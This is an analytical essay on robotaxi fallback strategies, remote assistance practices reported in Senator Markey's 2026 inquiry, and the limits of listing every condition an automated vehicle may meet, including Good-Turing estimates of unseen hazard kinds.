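Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, examine what should happen after a car has reached a minimal risk condition, the stopped state in which its fallback ends. They collected nearly 30 reasons a car might need to stop, including floods, roadworks with special signals, and a category they call "unexpected, unconsidered by design". Their study covers private cars, but its main finding also applies to robotaxis. The stopped state is only the least risky one available at the time, and its risk may still be unacceptable. Stopping on a motorway shoulder usually carries the least risk, while stopping in a motorway lane is usually unsafe. They rate stopping in a city lane as less dangerous because speed differences are smaller and drivers are more used to stopped cars. Their comparison covers only crash risk and leaves out the delay to an ambulance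 stuck behind the car.

The car must also choose how hard to brake, because gentle braking makes a rear-end collision less likely but lengthens the stopping distance. At 25 mph, a car that brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, stops in about 10 metres. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at the same rate, that driver needs a gap of about 17 metres to avoid a collision. If the car brakes at 2 metres per second squared and the driver behind still brakes at 6, the necessary gap falls to between 3 and 4 metres. But the car then takes about 31 metres to stop, so it would drive into a possible flood 20 metres ahead.

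To choose between these stops, the car has to analyse its surroundings, which it may be unable to do. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that reaches roadworks outside its ODD and continues under a remote operator's guidance. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can't control the car, and its own driving system may be unable to stop it properly because it wasn't designed to work there. An earlier simulation by several of the same researchers found that braking in a straight line on an urban road could be unsafe when another vehicle was following.

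One paper proposes allowing remote operation only where a dedicated system on board can still bring the car to an adequate stop. Kröger and Brettin similarly suggest keeping cars out of places where a fallback stop would be unacceptable, though the two papers share an author, so their agreement is not independent. Excluding such places would work for a known hazard, such as a long tunnel without a shoulder, but not for a water main that bursts on an ordinary street, because nobody would know to exclude that street.

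### Five fallbacks compared

| Fallback | Sensors | Map | Network | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | A view of following traffic, to choose how hard to brake | None | None | Blocks the road |
| Pull over | A reliable view of the kerb and the route to it | Legal and illegal stopping places | None | There may be no free or safe space |
| Creep clear of the lane | A close view on all sides | Lane edges and driveways | None, unless a person controls the move | May surprise other drivers |
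| Continue under a cautious default rule | A good view of the road and other traffic | Lanes, junctions and right of way | None | Continues through a hazard the car hasn't recognised |
| Ask a person | Pictures that show the problem | Useful for suggesting a route | A working connection and a free assistant | The car may have to wait in traffic |

Stopping in the lane needs the least equipment, so it is a sensible last resort for a car that has lost most of its sensors. According to Brettin and colleagues, the SAE J3016 standard cites it as an example of a strategy for limiting the damage from a failure, which is different from reaching a minimal risk condition.

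Pulling over keeps a car from blocking the road if there is somewhere to go. The Waymo car in Atlanta pulled over into a car park without recognising that it was flooded. A car that cannot tell whether the road surface is safe may also misjudge the surface beside it, so reversing over ground it has just crossed may be safer than pulling over.

Creeping clear means moving a short distance to any spot that lets traffic pass, even if the car couldn't legally park there. On the narrow San Francisco streets where fire engines met Waymo cars nose to nose, moving a few metres into a driveway might have been enough. Kröger and Brettin list ways in which moving a stopped car can make things worse. A remote operator could lose the connection partway through, a damaged car could swerve into the next lane, or the move could surprise drivers who expected the car to stay put.

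When no specific rule fits, a car can keep driving under a cautious default, such as never going too fast to stop within the stretch of road it can see is clear. If the car needs half a second for processing before it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it could drive at about 27 mph with 30 metres of clear road ahead, or about 18 mph with 15 metres. This rule would work fairly well in smoke or fog, but it wouldn't keep a car out of fresh concrete that its software has classified as clear road.

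A car can combine asking a person with any of the other options. If it stops in the lane and then asks, it blocks the road until the answer comes. If it pulls over or creeps clear first, a slow answer delays only its passenger. Where traffic law sets a default, as it does for dark signals, the car should generally follow it and proceed when the junction is clear. Otherwise, it should probably clear the lane before asking, and stop in the lane only when it can neither move aside nor continue safely.

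How much a remote human can help also depends on the type of condition. Hans and Walter argue that remote assistance can guide a stopped car through roadworks or an accident scene and help reroute it around bad weather. It can do little about moving objects, because the danger passes or causes a crash before a person can respond. Even a remote driver would usually take over too late. Hans and Walter give no measured success rates, but their argument fits the emergency cases fairly well, since a person can tell a car how to leave a closed street but the car has to get out of a fire engine's way by itself.

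Kröger and Brettin report that ISO 23793-1, a 2024 standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, requires human interaction before a car resumes operation after reaching a minimal risk condition. This is a reasonable check on one car with a possible fault. But if a single event stops hundreds of cars, staff must work through a queue of them, even when most could safely drive on.

### What Senator Markey's inquiry found

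On 3 February 2026, Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, sent seven companies 14 questions about remote assistance. His office published its findings as *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The table combines those findings with the companies' letters. "Delay" means the time a signal takes to travel one way between car and staff. It excludes the time a person needs to look and answer.

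| Company | Where staff work | Driving licence | One-way delay | Most that staff can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas and Pennsylvania | US | Not given | Give information or advice |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms | Suggest or approve driving choices |
| Motional | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 300 ms from car to staff, 80 ms back | Approve a plan or suggest a path |
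| Nuro | United States | US | 200 ms | Give limited, structured input |
| Tesla | Texas and California | US, held for at least three years | Not given | Drive the car at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | US or Philippine | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Suggest a path; specialists can move a stopped car at 2 mph |
| Zoox | United States | US | Worst case 333 ms | Suggest a path |

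Tesla and Waymo can both move a stopped car directly. Travelling 15 metres takes about 17 seconds at Waymo's 2 mph and about three and a half seconds at Tesla's 10 mph. Waymo said in February that it had never used its tool outside training, and described it as moving a car forward. The Atlanta passenger who said an agent had reversed her car out of floodwater may therefore have seen the car follow a suggested path.

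The companies' main defence is that their staff advise and do not drive. Aurora (2026) compared its staff to the dispatchers who help human truck drivers, and said that a truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answered. Waymo rejected Markey's comparison with aircraft dispatchers because its assistants answer one request and return to a shared pool, rather than monitoring particular cars. Waymo also cited a 2025 audit in which the certification company TÜV SÜD confirmed that Waymo's remote assistance programme followed industry best practice. Tesla is a partial exception because it lets staff take direct control after they have tried everything else.

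This defence works better against Markey's concern about delay than against his other concerns. His office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay could make remote *driving* dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous delay for remote *assistance*. Waymo's overseas connection adds about 200 milliseconds to a round trip. For a car that has already stopped, this is trivial compared with the seconds a person needs to answer or the minutes the car may spend in a queue.

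The defence is less informative about whether the advice is right. According to Markey's office, the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Markey's office asked whether the assistant held a US licence and whether a slow connection had supplied outdated pictures, but neither answer is known. Waymo says it trains its overseas staff on local road rules, so a Philippine licence doesn't by itself show that someone lacks the relevant knowledge.

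All seven companies said their cars would reject unsafe advice. A car can do this well when its sensors detect the danger, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. But a car often requests help because its interpretation of the scene is in doubt, and it then has to check the advice against that same interpretation. If the car had misread the bus's stop sign, it would have had no reason to reject advice to drive past the bus.

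The assistant usually sees through the car's own sensors, so their view is limited in a similar way. Kröger and Brettin also expect human errors to rise when a quiet shift suddenly becomes demanding. Working patterns vary widely between companies. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work under eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

Motional came closest to disclosing how often its staff help. It told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, and it attributes the change to better lane changing and avoidance. That is plausible, but the percentages don't show how often the cars needed help. If 90 of 100 interactions had been about obstacles, the share would drop to 6% if those 90 fell to fewer than one while the other ten stayed the same, or if the 90 stayed the same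 while the others rose from ten to 1,410. The first case is surely closer to the truth, but only the actual counts would show how much less help the cars need.

Markey (2026) asked the federal vehicle-safety regulator to investigate, while granting that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup.

### When the answer comes late

While a stopped car waits for an answer, traffic keeps arriving behind it, so the total delay grows faster than the length of the wait. If *q* vehicles arrive each minute and can't get past, a stop of *T* minutes delays them by a total of roughly *q* × *T*² / 2 vehicle-minutes, not counting the time the queue takes to clear. With ten arrivals a minute, a two-minute stop causes 20 vehicle-minutes of delay, a four-minute stop causes 80, and a ten-minute stop causes 500.

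Companies' fallbacks for a lost connection don't necessarily cover a long wait for remote help. If a Waymo car has a perfect connection but 50 requests ahead of it in the queue, its instruction to pull over when the connection is lost might never take effect. Aurora's commitment is better worded, since it applies if a specialist doesn't answer "for whatever reason". A time limit like the one suggested for dark signals would also cover long waits.

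A stopped robotaxi can also cause others to stop, by blocking the one behind it or taking the last free kerb space. Let *r* be the average number of further robotaxi stops that each stop causes. If *r* is below 1, ten initial stops lead to 10 / (1 − *r*) in total, which is 12.5 when *r* is 0.2 and 50 when *r* is 0.8. If *r* is 1 or above, the number keeps growing until few robotaxis in the area are still moving.

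A small fleet keeps *r* low because the next vehicle usually has a human driver who can go around. In a dense fleet, the next vehicle may be another robotaxi with the same software, as happened at Lake and Arguello Streets on 4 July. The stops in the December backlog were not independent, because the cars were making similar requests at the same time. Kröger and Brettin mention a simpler version of the problem at the end of their paper, which is that a road shoulder may not have room for several stopped vehicles.

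### Who pays for a needless stop

As the flood example showed, a car with the same sensors can wrongly keep driving less often only by stopping needlessly more often. But that example was worked out as if one party bore all the consequences of both errors.

Most of the harm from a needless stop can fall on people who never chose to use a robotaxi. The passenger arrives late, and the company loses some fares and perhaps sends someone to collect the car. In the two-minute example, the passenger loses two minutes, while the drivers behind lose a total of 20 minutes. If a bus is blocked, the total is higher because everyone on board is delayed. If an ambulance is in the queue, its patient may be harmed far more than anyone else.

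A car that keeps driving when it should stop can injure its passenger, a road worker or someone in another car. The company could also lose the car, owe compensation, face a recall and possibly lose its permit. An operator that considered only its own interests would therefore tend to make its cars stop too readily, especially on busy streets, where the delay falls on others. Competition partly offsets this, since passengers may abandon a service that keeps stopping.

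San Francisco is considering a fee for operators whose robotaxis block emergency responses. The fee would not cover needless stops that delay only ordinary drivers or bus passengers. To charge for those, regulators would need to know how many times the cars stopped, how long each stop lasted and how many vehicles it held up.

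## Whether the list of conditions can ever be complete

An operator that doesn't want to rely on fallbacks could try to write a longer list of conditions. The argument that it could never finish is that conditions combine into more cases than anyone can check, rare conditions are numerous enough to matter as a group, and new ones keep appearing on the street. This argument applies only to lists detailed enough to determine what a car should do, since an operator could complete any list trivially by adding the restrictive default, "everything else is out of bounds".

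### Conditions multiply when they combine

In their 2019 paper *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik sort what developers have to check along four axes: the operational design domain (ODD), the objects and events a car must respond to, the manoeuvres it makes, and its own faults and limitations. They argue that developers generally have to either exclude each combination across the four axes or make sure the car can handle it. Their lists fill several pages, but they call the result "almost certainly incomplete".

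Suppose a company describes each scene with ten attributes that can each take four values, such as dry, rain, fog or snow for the weather. That gives 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, and an eleventh attribute would raise the total to 4,194,304. Real lists can be smaller. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's table of limits for their self-parking car has six attributes with two to five levels each, or 1,350 combinations, but none of those attributes covers other road users.

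Some combinations can't occur. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) notes that *n* independent yes-or-no features produce 2ⁿ scene classes, and uses trees to remove impossible ones, such as overtaking on a one-lane road. In the ten-attribute example, ruling out snow in the two warmest of four temperature bands removes two of the 16 pairs of weather and temperature. That still leaves 917,504 combinations, so a company would need many such exclusions to make the total manageable.

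A thousand computers could simulate a million combinations of conditions in under 18 hours, at one minute per combination. But each combination covers countless actual scenes, which differ in details such as how far away a pedestrian is, and a car can handle one scene and fail in another.

Engineers can also test pairs of conditions instead of full combinations. Shinde and colleagues cite this kind of combinatorial coverage as a workable substitute. Ten attributes with four values each have only 720 pairs of values, and each test covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. This works if no failure needs more than two conditions at once.

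Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives an example in which the right action depends on how a stop sign, a person and a pole are connected. If a person rests a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If the pole is not fixed in the ground, the person is probably a construction worker holding the sign, and the car has to wait until the worker turns it to "slow". Any decent set of training data contains all three, but tests that cover every pair could miss how the three are connected.

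### Rare kinds are common as a group

In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The worlds differ only in how many kinds of surprise they contain.

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once every | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises in a billion test miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
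| Kinds seen in testing | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after engineers fix every kind seen | With luck, no surprises left | 1.01 million |

Risk has a *heavy tail* when each rare kind of hazard is negligible but together they make up much of the risk. In one hypothetical case, a billion miles of testing and a thousand repairs make the car about 1% better. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a heavy tail could make a simple process of driving, failing and fixing ineffective. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that finding enough of the unknown hazards might cost more than any company could afford.

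The numbers are invented, and real surprises don't all occur equally often. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. In his later essay he writes that we should expect a heavy tail on open roads, but he gives no measurements. A real city probably falls between the two worlds, with some kinds of surprise that happen every week and many that a fleet will see only once.

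Koopman defines an edge case as anything the training data under-represents, even if it is common on the street. His team found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. The federal regulator made a related point in July when it refused to accept emergency scenes as edge cases.

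### New kinds keep arriving

A list of conditions that is complete in January may be incomplete by June, because the world changes. This is a stronger objection than the number of combinations and rare conditions, which shows only that a complete list would be impractical. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) quotes the provision in ISO 21448 under which a company may have to reconsider its risk evaluation if the environment or traffic rules change. One such change is California's electronic geofence messages, which no robotaxi had a legal duty to obey before July 2026.

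Robotaxis also create new conditions. No one could have recorded a line of driverless cars waiting behind a disabled one, as happened at Lake and Arguello Streets, before fleets existed. The cars also change, and Koopman (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a safety mailing list, that every software update potentially invalidates earlier experience, so a company may need to recheck a condition it crossed off last year.

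### What the 2019 list already contained

Koopman and Fratrik had already listed most of the conditions behind the failures in San Francisco, San Antonio and elsewhere. Their lists include floods, construction crews, parades, street festivals and people directing traffic. They also include the availability of traffic lights, communication bandwidth, depleted batteries and one remote operator supervising several vehicles. Fresh concrete is missing, although construction zones and "transient keep-out zones" come close.

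They published this more than four years before the Cruise car sank into the concrete. An incomplete list can evidently still be very useful, and they wanted theirs to stop companies from overlooking problems that somebody already knew about. Being unable to list everything is therefore a poor excuse for leaving out floods.

A car can still fail in a condition that its operator has named. Tech Brew (2026) uses Waymo's trouble with school buses as an example of a situation too common to count as an edge case. Koopman cites a news report that a school district tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for its buses. He suspects that software trained as a single network, from sensor data to driving commands, is harder to correct one behaviour at a time, but says the cause is still unsettled.

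### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

ISO 21448 doesn't require a complete list. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard's criterion is whether the likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario is "sufficiently small". The standard includes 16 suggested methods for evaluating the remaining risk but sets no numerical threshold.

A company can estimate part of that likelihood from its own records. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply it to machine learning, with data from wearable sensors and hospital records. If a log contains *n* events, and *N*₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once, the chance that the next event is of a new kind is about

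*N*₁ / *n*.

Of the *n* events in the log, *N*₁ are the only one of their kind. If one event is removed at random, the chance that the rest include none of its kind is therefore *N*₁/*n*. The next event should have about the same chance of being a new kind.

Suppose a fleet has logged 1,000 anomalies, and 15 kinds occur only once. The estimated chance that the next anomaly will be of a kind never recorded is 15 / 1,000, or 1.5%. If the fleet logs 500 anomalies a month, about 7 or 8 of next month's should be of new kinds. The count of 15 could easily have been 10 or 20 by chance, so anything from 5 to 10 would be unremarkable.

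One earlier example may not be enough to train or test a car, so Pal and colleagues also count kinds of event with too few examples. If six kinds appear exactly twice in the log, the chance that the next event belongs to a kind seen exactly once is about 2 × 6 / 1,000, or 1.2%. The reasoning is the same as before, since 12 of the 1,000 events have exactly one other event of their kind in the log. Including kinds never seen, 2.7% of events, or 13 or 14 a month, would be of kinds for which the company had at most one example.

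The estimate differs between Koopman's two worlds, even though the overall rate of surprises is the same. In each world, the log contains 1,000 surprises after a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, almost certainly none appears just once, so the estimated chance that the next surprise will be a new kind is zero. If there are 100,000 kinds, about 990 appear just once, so the estimated chance is 99%.

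### What can go wrong with the estimate

The result depends heavily on how the company divides and counts its events:

| Log | *N*₁ | *n* | Chance that the next event is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 1,000 | 1.5% |
| Nine single items, such as a ladder and a mattress, merged as "debris" | 6 | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| Kinds split into day and night versions, leaving 60 singles | 60 | 1,000 | 6% |
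| Original plus 1,500 dark-signal events from one blackout | 15 | 2,500 | 0.6% |

The street is the same in the first three rows. A company could get a low number by using broad labels, and Pal and colleagues note that merging kinds like this understates the gap. A sensible rule would be to treat two events as the same kind only if the same written behaviour handles both. A ladder and a mattress could then share a label if the car should steer around either, but a power cable would need its own.

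Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues found a similar effect in drone recordings of German highways (*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, 2025). They used a neural network to sort three-second scenes into 64, 128 or 253 categories, then asked how many scenes a dataset needs for 95% confidence that it includes every category above a chosen frequency.

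| Categories | Scenes needed: frequency of 1 in 1,000 | Scenes needed: frequency of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 296,292 |

The training set had 9,841 scenes. According to the first column, that was enough to call the set complete with 64 categories, but only about a third of the number needed with 128. With too few categories, though, the network may group scenes that have little in common.

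A rough rule explains most of the table. The number of scenes needed for a 95% chance of seeing something at least once is about three divided by its frequency, or 3,000 scenes at 1 in 1,000 and 300,000 at 1 in 100,000. Finer sorting also creates known categories with very few scenes. A category with only one of the 9,841 scenes has an estimated frequency of about 1 in 10,000, so it alone requires about 30,000 scenes. In the last column, the hypothetical new category is rarer than any of these, so it determines the number of scenes needed.

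Roßberg and colleagues call their figures approximate because they could run only a fraction of the simulations their method required. They also balanced the data between lane keeping and lane changes, so the frequencies don't match those on a real highway.

The blackout row in the table of logs shows a different problem. The estimate assumes that events are independent, but a power cut produces hundreds of the same kind in one evening. These events increase *n* without changing *N*₁, so the fleet appears to have fewer surprises ahead, even though the events provide information only about dark signals. Counting the blackout as one event would avoid this.

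The formula also counts a new kind of costume and a new kind of hole in the road equally. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each kind by its consequences, but nobody can weight a kind they haven't seen. The kinds seen once can serve as a guide to the unseen ones. If 14 of the 15 seen once have a harm of 1 and the last has a harm of 100, the average is 7.6. Most of that average comes from one event, so another like it could change the estimate a lot.

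The most serious limit of the estimate for robotaxis is that a log contains only what a person or system detected. If a car classifies a dangerous surface as ordinary road and crosses it safely by luck, it logs no anomaly. The estimate therefore covers only the new kinds of conditions that the company would detect, and it may miss the confident errors that worry safety engineers most.

### Rules for conditions nobody has named

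An opposing view is that operators shouldn't aim for a complete list, because broad rules such as "do not enter a surface you cannot verify" can cover hazards the specification doesn't name. A landslide, a collapsed drain and a burst pipe can all leave a road that won't hold a car, and this rule covers all three. New causes may keep appearing, but there are only a few ways a surface can be unsafe to drive on. It can be missing, give way, trap the wheels or offer too little grip.

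Koopman and Fratrik's lists and Koopman's later essay supply conditions on which to try the rule:

| Condition | Does the rule cover it? | What the car has to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Washed-out bridge | Yes | That the road stops, from far enough away to brake |
| Oil on dry asphalt | Yes | Low grip, before a wheel touches the oil |
| Thick layer of fallen leaves | Yes, though the road is usually sound | What lies under the leaves |
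| Downed power line | No, because the surface may be sound | A thin cable that might be live |
| Funeral procession | No | That separate cars belong together |

The washed-out bridge is the best case for the rule. If lidar finds no ground where the map shows a road, the car has a good reason to stop, even if the specification never mentions bridges.

The rule's wording covers oil, but oil may look like a damp patch or an old repair, and the car can measure the grip directly only once a wheel is on it. Leaves would trigger the rule too often, because they hide the road surface and the car would stop on tree-lined streets every autumn. Koopman and Fratrik list falling leaves among the things that should not set off a false alarm.

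Covering the power line requires a broader rule, perhaps "do not enter a space you cannot verify", which would make the car check for thin cables and low branches as well as the road surface. That rule still wouldn't stop a car from driving into a gap in a funeral procession, because the space is empty and safe to enter. Broad rules miss some cases too, though fewer than a list of causes does.

The hardest part of the rule to satisfy is "verify". An ordinary planner lets the car enter a stretch of road unless the software reports a hazard. Under this rule, the car would enter only with positive evidence that the road was sound, and a high score for "road" isn't such evidence. A record that another vehicle of similar weight had just driven over the same spot would be better evidence. Cars in a fleet could share such records, but the first car to arrive after a landslide would have no recent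 ones. Koopman and Fratrik make the same point about temporary obstacles, which some vehicle has to be the first to detect.

A strict rule also causes needless stops. Suppose a car fails to verify one harmless 100-metre stretch in 10,000. A five-mile trip has about 80 stretches, so roughly one trip in 125 would include a needless stop. At Waymo's 450,000 trips a week, that would be about 3,600 needless stops a week.

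Broad rules are still worth writing because they specify what the car must do in situations a list would miss. They turn many specification gaps into perception failures, which engineers can at least test for. But they don't prevent confident errors, which Koopman expects machine learning to make in these situations.

### What companies and researchers claim about coverage

The recent taxonomies make modest claims. Shinde and colleagues know of no public metric for how well a set of test scenarios covers a behaviour specification, and they leave developing one to future work. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance expect the limits they set to change, since simulated drives can reveal failures inside boundaries that engineers had accepted as safe. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, note that even a detailed formal description of a domain depends on people's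 understanding of how conditions vary. Writing the description in precise notation doesn't add anything those people failed to think of.

Companies sound more certain. Kodiak, which develops driverless trucks, says its safety case combines a model of risk with a tool that searches for edge cases likely to cause collisions, and that it can therefore "precisely understand the key areas of risk". This may be a good way to find problems, but the company's description doesn't include how many kinds of edge case the tool has found or how often it still finds new ones, so an outsider can't judge how many are left to find.

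Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels edge-case data, told Tech Brew that many executives would be comfortable with a bar of 99.9%, but that traditional carmakers have learned the bar is closer to 99.997%. The second figure allows about one thirty-third as many failures, but it is hard to use without knowing what it is a percentage of. Ong's company also benefits if customers believe they need more data.

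Koopman thinks the right question is whether companies can catch *enough* edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk. He believes this is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all, and that robotaxis will depend on remote assistants until then. His judgement can't be confirmed or refuted from the public data.

Outsiders can check a published list for a particular condition, as with dark signals in the catalogue by Shinde and colleagues, but they can't check coverage from news reports or the safety case summary that California requires.

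A regulator could ask for more without making a company publish its incidents. An auditor could use the first 1,000 anomalies in the company's log to estimate how many of the next 500 would be of a new kind, then count how many were. If the estimate was 7 or 8 and the count was 30, either the company's categories were unstable or the streets had changed. The auditor would need to see the rules for sorting events into kinds and check that nobody had rewritten them between the two sets.
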